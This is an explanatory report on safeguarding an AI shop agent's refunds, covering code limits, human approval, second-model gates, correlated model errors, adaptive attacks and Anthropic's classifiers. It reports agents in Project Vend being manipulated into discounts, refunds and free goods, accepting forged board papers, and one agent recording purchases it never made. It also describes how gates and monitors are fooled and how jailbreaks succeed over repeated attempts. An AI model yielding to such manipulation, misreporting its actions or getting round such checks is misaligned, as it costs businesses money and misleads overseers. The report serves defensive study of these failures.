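A customer's story can't move the limit because the story isn't part of the calculation. A refund limit only has to check that

refund requested ≤ price paid − refunds already made

For the $149 order, the code refuses because 10,000 is more than 149. Like the gate, this check needs the shop's own records and has to cover every tool that can give money away. If it also counts a replacement as a full refund, the same comparison enforces both of the shop's rules, because nothing is left to refund once the $150 replacement has gone out.

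The check in Google's demonstration is much cruder. It searches the database command for the sample order's price, "149.00", and blocks the command if that text is missing. It would block a correct refund of $134.10 after a 10% restocking deduction, although calculating such deductions is part of the agent's job. Saboo and Dong sensibly recommend rerunning automated tests whenever the instructions or the model change, but their sample tests don't reveal this fault because they try only refunds of $149 and $10,000.

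Willison would go further and give agents no access to data or tools that could do harm. A shop could have its agent collect the details of each claim and leave all refunds to staff, but it would then lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

### The largest possible loss

A limit on each refund doesn't stop undeserved refunds below it. If the limit is *c* and customers make *N* false claims, the most the shop can pay out is

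*L* = *c* × *N*

With a limit of $149, 68 successful claims would cost $10,132, more than the single refund that Google's gateway blocks. One customer could make all 68 claims on the same order unless the code counted earlier refunds, in which case the claims would need 68 different orders. Even then, a shop that sells 1,000 items a month at $150 each could in principle refund its entire revenue of $150,000.

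A second limit, on total refunds, can lower this figure. If the agent may refund no more than $2,000 a day, it can pay out at most $60,000 in a 30-day month, however many false claims it accepts. However, honest customers have to wait once the day's money runs out, and a manipulator could use it up early.

The second model lowers the loss the shop should expect, and the limit caps the loss if that model fails. In the earlier example, 6% of attempts got past both the acting model and the gate. At that rate, 100 false claims of $150 would cost the shop about $900, compared with a largest possible loss of $15,000. An opponent who learned to get past the gate could raise the loss, but not above $15,000.

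Fixed limits suit refunds because every order has a price. Contracts are harder to limit because code can cap their value and length but can't detect an unfavourable clause. A spending limit also doesn't restrict what the agent promises.

### Rules that code can and cannot enforce

Many business rules are as easy to code as a refund limit. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), including 42 of the airline agent's 51, and that all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. The airline rules are a better guide to a real business than the medical rules, which a language model wrote.

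They then measured how often agents broke the codable rules when the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions. On 50 airline tasks, agents running on GPT-4o did so in 52% of tasks and agents running on GPT-5 in 20%. Adding the checks necessarily reduced both figures to zero, because the same checks defined violations and blocked them. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before. The share completed rose from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, which could easily be chance, and from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant, which was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check blocks an action and gives a reason, the agent tries a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong one.

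The remaining rules concern tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. It is unclear whether a customer who writes "What are you going to do about this?" has asked. Code could require the customer to reply with the exact word "compensation", but that would change the rule and exclude many customers who had clearly asked without using that word.

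Coding a policy often changes it in this way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the codable parts of retail, airline and telecom policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools. An automated process drafted the rules and people corrected them, but two were still stricter than the policies they came from.

The shop's hardest decisions depend on facts outside its records or on what seems fair. Code can't determine whether an item arrived broken, whether a photograph shows this customer's parcel, or whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. If the shop doesn't trust a model with these decisions either, a person has to make them.

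### How well people catch dangerous commands

Human approval works only if people read what they approve, and Claude Code users often don't seem to. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention as requests pile up. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would accept them too. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

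The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's gate stopped 937 of them, or 89%, and missed only 6 that a tester caught. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failures, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

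The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They worked on someone else's code, a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they had been hired to complete a set of tasks. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also sells the gate, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the gate blocked in this study, so the 89% is an incomplete measure of the gate's performance.

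Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which was not run by a gate vendor. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these seven. But their task was far easier than finding one bad command among dozens, because they had only 18 plain-language descriptions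 to review and should have refused more than a third of them.

Asking for approval less often did not help by itself. In another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Those participants stopped about 54% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 may be too small a change to affect fatigue, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will examine whatever a model passes to them.

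A third group could set fixed rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. A shop that decides its limits case by case could therefore end up with very few.

### What the person sees

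People can't judge a command if they don't know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval prompt should contain. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

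| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

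Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference could be due to chance. Even on the best screen, people who knew their job was to look for problems approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The better screens also took about twice as long. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes, which few people would tolerate, while three would take less than two minutes. If a shop's manager gets only a few requests a day, each request can show the order, the earlier replacement and the total cost of saying yes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether the action can be undone.

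### Asking about plans and exceptions

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. This suggests asking people to approve the plan, when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve and it is still easy to change course. The figures aren't evidence that people are better at spotting danger in plans, because a user may reject a plan in favor of another approach, and Anthropic's experiment didn't put dangerous steps into plans. Approving a plan also protects the user only if code then stops the agent from deviating from it.

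Experienced users already seem to supervise in this broader way. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. That suits programming, where people can undo many mistakes, but interrupting an agent after it has sent $600 may not recover the money.

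For the shop, the best reason to ask the manager is that she knows whether she promised the customer $600 and has the authority to make an exception, not that people are more vigilant than models. Her answer should reach the payment software through a channel that neither the customer nor the agent can write to. Otherwise, the agent could report an approval she never gave.

### Dividing the decisions

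*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which code first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. An action's category depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. The evidence on approval fatigue is a reason to send the person far fewer of the remaining actions and have a second model handle the ordinary ones.

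According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, built a simple prototype of this in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a similar model check, reports that its tool interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. Neither figure shows how many harmful actions got through.

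In the shop, the division might look like this.

| Decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| A refund that would take the total above the price paid | Code refuses it |
| An ordinary claim within the limits | A second model checks it against the shop's records |
| An exception to the limits, or a promise missing from the records | The manager |

The actions left to the second model still need a low limit. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on violations that code can't catch from the agent's choice of tool alone. The guard cut the attack success rate by 40% to 44% compared with writing the policy into the agent's instructions, so more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded still did.

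The limit also has to cover a customer's total claims over a period. Otherwise, a customer with four orders could split a $600 demand into four false claims of $150, and none of them would reach the manager.

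## Whether two models fail together

The shop's second model is useful only for claims the acting model gets wrong. If the acting model would have refused a false claim, checking it again gains nothing, and if both models accept it, the shop pays for the check as well as the refund. A second model therefore needs to have a low miss rate and to miss different cases from the acting model.

### The chance that both miss

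Suppose the acting model misses a share *m*₁ of harmful cases and the second model misses a share *m*₂. The chance that both miss the same case is

*P*(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *c*

where *c* is the covariance of their misses. It is positive when the two models tend to miss the same cases and negative when they tend to miss different ones.

If each model misses 20% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, *c* is zero and 4% of harmful cases get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, *c* is 16 percentage points and 20% get past both, so the second model adds nothing. In the best case, the second model catches everything the first one misses, so *c* is −4 points and no harmful case gets past both.

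Researchers usually report the correlation, which is the covariance *c* rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For two models that each have a 20% miss rate, *c* is 0.16 times the correlation.

| Correlation of misses | Cases both models miss | Share of the acting model's misses that the second model also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

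The last column matters most to a buyer. At a correlation of 0.4, a second model that catches 80% of harmful cases overall catches only about half of the ones the acting model missed.

Two models' misses can have a positive covariance even if the models don't resemble each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose neither model misses any of the easy half of the cases, and each independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each model then misses 20% of all cases, and both miss the same 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all cases.

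The earlier estimate that 6 of 100 manipulation attempts would get past both the acting model and a gate holds only if their failures are uncorrelated. If all of the gate's misses fell on attempts that had persuaded the acting model, 15 would get past both.

### A shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount

Anthropic has run a real shop with one model in charge, and later with a second model supervising the first. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the workplace chat service Slack. Its instructions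 were to make a profit.

The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and many others then got it to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The steepest loss came after it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost, partly because it quoted prices without looking anything up.

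The same agent refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, which safety training covers, but it gave in when a colleague asked for a discount. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree. It also warned that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might go wrong for similar reasons.

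### A manager with the same weaknesses

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) tested something close to that warning. Anthropic and Andon Labs put another agent, Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. Seymour's rules required its approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price, which made it a gate in this report's terms. It also gave orders by setting sales targets.

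Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

We can't infer Seymour's miss rate from an 89% approval rate, because some of those customers may have deserved leniency. The rise in refunds is more worrying, because a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does. If a shop selling $10 items cut its 25% discounts from 100 to 20, it would save $200, but 20 extra refunds would cancel that out. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

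Seymour also missed a legal problem in a request from an engineer who hadn't flattered, hurried or lied to either model. The engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both models welcomed the idea, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. Neither model checked whether the contract was legal. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

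Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. That fits the onion contract well, but the lenient approvals may have another cause, which Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. Seymour started out strict but would agree to an exception when Claudius replied that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and after some discussion the two would arrive at the same view. Petersson suspects that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

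So Claudius passed Seymour the customer's story and its own reasons for giving in, along with the request. Anthropic later withheld this kind of text from auto mode's gate. A model from another company might have given in to the same arguments, and a second copy of Claude that saw only the price, the cost and the margin rule might have refused. Project Vend doesn't show whether the shared model or the shared story led Seymour to give in, because both were present.

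### Procedures and a separate role

Other changes helped more. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting on a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also showed what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect payment before it placed an order.

Anthropic also added a third agent, Clothius, to design and order custom clothing and other branded goods. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than Seymour partly because the roles were clearly separate, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also didn't have to judge Claudius's decisions, so shared blind spots mattered less.

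Any of several other changes could explain some of the fall in discounts after Seymour arrived, because this was not a controlled experiment. Between the two phases, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added tools and opened more shops. The customers also grew tired of asking for deals.

### Seventy journalists and a board coup

In November 2025, Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom a similar machine for three weeks. Reporter Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, covers a version with one agent and then a version with two.

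The single agent, again running on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could message it, but gave in to persuasion once nearly 70 journalists had joined the chat. One of them told it that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. He had made up the rule, but the agent complied and cut all prices to zero. It also bought a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

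The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as its chief executive. For a while, it refused price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist supplied forged company papers, in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, the two discussed it, and Seymour accepted it, after which everything was free again.

Seymour, the second model, had no independent way to check the forgery, because it learned about the board's decision from Claudius, which had learned about it from the journalist. Seymour's authority also depended on what people said in the chat. Something similar had happened at Anthropic before Seymour took the job, when employees voted on a name for the new chief executive. One of them convinced Claudius that the vote had elected a human colleague to the post, and the project's overseers had to step in. A gate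 is safer if its authority comes from software that nobody in the conversation can change.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom failure may have happened because the long conversation filled the model's context window, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Anthropic said this model also had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to customers. A gate that started afresh for each decision would at least avoid the problem of a long conversation.

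Later agents seem to do better. Backlund said that with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius quoted fewer prices that were too low and needed less supervision from Seymour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break another Andon agent, Vendo. It rejected a forged letter naming senior staff, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it recorded purchases it hadn't made. A manager that relied on Vendo's notes would have made the same mistake.

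### How often models share mistakes

Project Vend tested only Claude models. Researchers have compared how models from different companies answer the same questions, to find out whether those models also err together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise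 found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

These results are good evidence that models share wrong beliefs, but we can't put the 60% into the formula for joint misses. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. When a refund is bad, a gate's only wrong answer is to approve it, so two gates that both miss always agree.

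Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula needs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If *k* models vote and the average correlation is *r*, their votes are worth about

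*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli also tested whether the models erred together merely because some items were hard, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

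If two checks each miss 20% of harmful cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 10% of harmful cases. Correlations for individual pairs in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which would put the joint miss rate between about 7% and 14%, so it matters a good deal which models are paired. But many of Kohli's items were sentences on which people disagreed, so the figures may not carry over to refunds, where a record often determines the right answer.

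Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.21, between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the most accurate frontier judges were more strongly correlated, even across providers. A shop that picks the two best models could therefore find that their remaining mistakes overlap heavily. It might still prefer them, because if each model misses 5% of cases, the share that both miss can't exceed 5%, however similar the models are.

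Nobody has established why the errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists shared training material, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders as possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

### A checker from another developer

Even if all models share some mistakes, a business still has to decide whether to buy its checker from the company that made its acting model. The best direct evidence that models are especially weak at catching their own mistakes comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models answered questions about medical images and each then judged the wrong answers from all six. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, even after the analysis allowed for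 how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

The pattern in mathematics is less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models look for errors in their own and one another's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5 was worse at catching a competitor's errors than its own. All three were best at catching errors by the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that the subtlety of an error can matter more than which model made it.

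*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers in a setting closer to ordinary business work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The reviewer looking for the errors was either Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On its own, GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than a fresh session of Claude. But the two models caught partly different errors, so one review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing alone, so a cheap checker isn't worth paying for just because it comes from another company.

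The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Its advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore reflect GPT-5.4's ability at the task more than the fact that GPT-5.4 comes from a different developer. Song's study is also a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and the raw outputs needed to verify the same-model sessions are missing. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how well a model catches its own mistakes, which is where *Verification Mirage* found the special weakness.

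These studies give a business a modest reason to choose a strong checker from another developer. They don't justify assuming that the two models miss errors independently, and even Song's mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

### Separate evidence

Two models can also fail together because they read the same false document. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, separated this cause from similarity between models by varying both the evidence and the model family. Twelve small models from four families checked proposed payments. Each model read one of three sources of evidence, and every family had a model reading each source.

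Each attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through a single source and fooled only models that read that source. Those models could come from any of the four families, so using models from different developers gave little protection against a forged document. Having the models read different documents was much more effective. Zanolini found the same pattern in later tests with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

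A business can use this by requiring approvals from models that read different sources, with at least two sources represented, instead of counting approvals. On new test data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. However, one attack made so many models refuse correct payments that the remaining approvals all came from a single source, which the two-source rule rejects. No voting rule for the twelve models could handle every attack in the test. For the attacks Zanolini measured, the problem disappeared when a simple program also compared the payment's details with the records.

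A model from another company does little to catch the invented refund if it reads the same chat about the manager's promise. Even a second copy of the acting model would help more if it read the shop's own records instead. But Zanolini's results assume that the person requesting the payment is honest. When the customer is lying, the second model needs information that the customer didn't supply.

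### Where people and the gate both failed

The formula applies equally to a model paired with a person, and Anthropic's study of paid testers provides the counts. Anthropic's gate and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the gate blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the gate had allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures and the totals.

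| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two models missed 110 of the same commands. If their misses had been independent, we would expect them to share about 100 (116 × 910 / 1,053). The covariance is therefore slightly positive, just under one percentage point, and the correlation is about 0.09, far below the 0.39 between Kohli's models.

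Even this small overlap matters, because a person would most need to catch commands that the gate let through. Testers stopped only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the gate also stopped. Chance would not usually produce a difference this large if every command were a separate case, but the result is less certain if many testers saw the same few commands.

Adding the testers to the gate would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small mainly because the testers approved almost everything. Overlap between their misses and the gate's also reduced it. The testers would have caught 6 of the gate's 116 misses, compared with about 16 if the misses had been independent, which would still have left about 100.

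### The same model in a different job

A second copy of the same model can still help. In COAX-Bench, wardens from the target's own model family sharply reduced successful manipulation, even when they were no more capable than the target. They could not have done so if similar models always failed together.

*VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns checking the results of long tasks, suggests several reasons why a checker might catch errors that the original model missed, even when both are the same model. The checker can compare rival answers that the original never saw side by side, and it can focus on one claim. It may have the same tools but use them to look up the fact in doubt. It can also follow a list of checks drawn from earlier failures. All of these change what the model reads or the task it is given.

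Just opening a new session changes much less. In Song's data, Claude reviewed work both in a fresh session and in the session that produced it. It scored 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original one on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

This may help explain the difference between a warden and Seymour. The warden had one narrow task, a list of warning signs and no conversation with the manipulator, while Seymour had to meet sales targets, keep customers happy and deal with an employee who kept arguing for exceptions. Nobody has tested the two arrangements against each other, so this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that a shop should keep its checker out of discussions with the acting model.

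The shop can also measure how often both models make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues, who studied the ten judges, recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. The shop could run both models on 100 refund claims it knows to be false and count the claims that both accept. The count would be a rough guide, since 10 joint misses out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%.

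## Whether a check holds against an opponent who studies it

If a shop tests its two models on 100 past refund claims it knows to be false, it learns how they handle lies that customers have already told. Those customers weren't trying to get past a second model, and probably didn't know there was one. Someone who does know can keep changing the story until it works, and the test can't show how long that would take.

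### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A gate's miss rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the gate can choose different ones. Suppose a gate misses 5 of the 100 claims, a miss rate of 5%, and all 5 concern orders that the buyer sent as a gift. An attacker who works out what the 5 have in common will send only claims of that kind, and the gate will then miss nearly all of them, although the gate itself has not changed.

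In August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic reported that none of Trajectory Labs' attacks on auto mode had succeeded, Rehberger published a new attack that usually succeeded. As Crosley points out, Trajectory Labs hadn't tried that attack, so both results can be true. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

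A second model that reads the attacker's text can be attacked too. A warden follows the whole conversation, so a customer can choose a story that persuades the agent without making the warden object. If the warden is an off-the-shelf model with a short instruction, the customer can practise on a similar one without the shop seeing the failed attempts. A gate that sees only the proposed action gives the customer far fewer ways to influence it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists how much context a check should see as an open question, because extra context helps a model decide but also exposes it to prompt injection.

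### What repetition does to a small chance

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. An attacker who can send messages for free therefore doesn't need good odds on any one of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques, and that Anthropic considers this rate a meaningful risk.

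Real attempts are not independent. AI companies publish a system card, a report on their own tests, with each major model, and Anthropic's cards now show how an attacker's success rate grows with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the July 2026 card that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

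| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

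In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some scenarios can be broken almost at once while others can't be broken by anything the attacker tries, so more attempts at those don't help. An attacker who learns from each failure could still succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Added safeguards moderately reduced attacks on Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The success rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, so the safeguards stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test may have covered only a few scenarios. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A business therefore needs figures for the setting in which it will use the agent.

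Newer models do much better. On the Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the method used earlier for auto mode's zero result would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate, but only for attacks like those in the test.

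Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But in separate tests of its behavior as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. The second result matters more for the shop, because there the malicious request comes from the user.

### Five days of public attack

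Learned checks have held up best at the narrower job of keeping a chat model from explaining how to make weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude with two classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. One reads the user's message. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model produced examples of each, and the team varied these by translating, rephrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

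The first test was a two-month contest in red-teaming, or trying to break a system to find its faults. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the guarded system they tested was unusable in practice because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

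A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. But the 95% comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it has the weakness described above, even though the set included some kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data.

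Anthropic then let the public try. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic article that accompanied the research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions in February 2025. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. One such discovery in 300,000 chats is a success rate of about 0.0003%, which would look excellent in a table of results even though the person who made it could get past the classifiers on every question.

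The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

### The 2026 successor

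Later tests found more faults in the first design, some of them because one classifier saw only the question and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. To save computation, a lighter check runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier.

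In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal states that Claude already computes as it writes, so it takes little extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got more than five of the eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

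| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

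Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, that version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it requires roughly 1% more computation.

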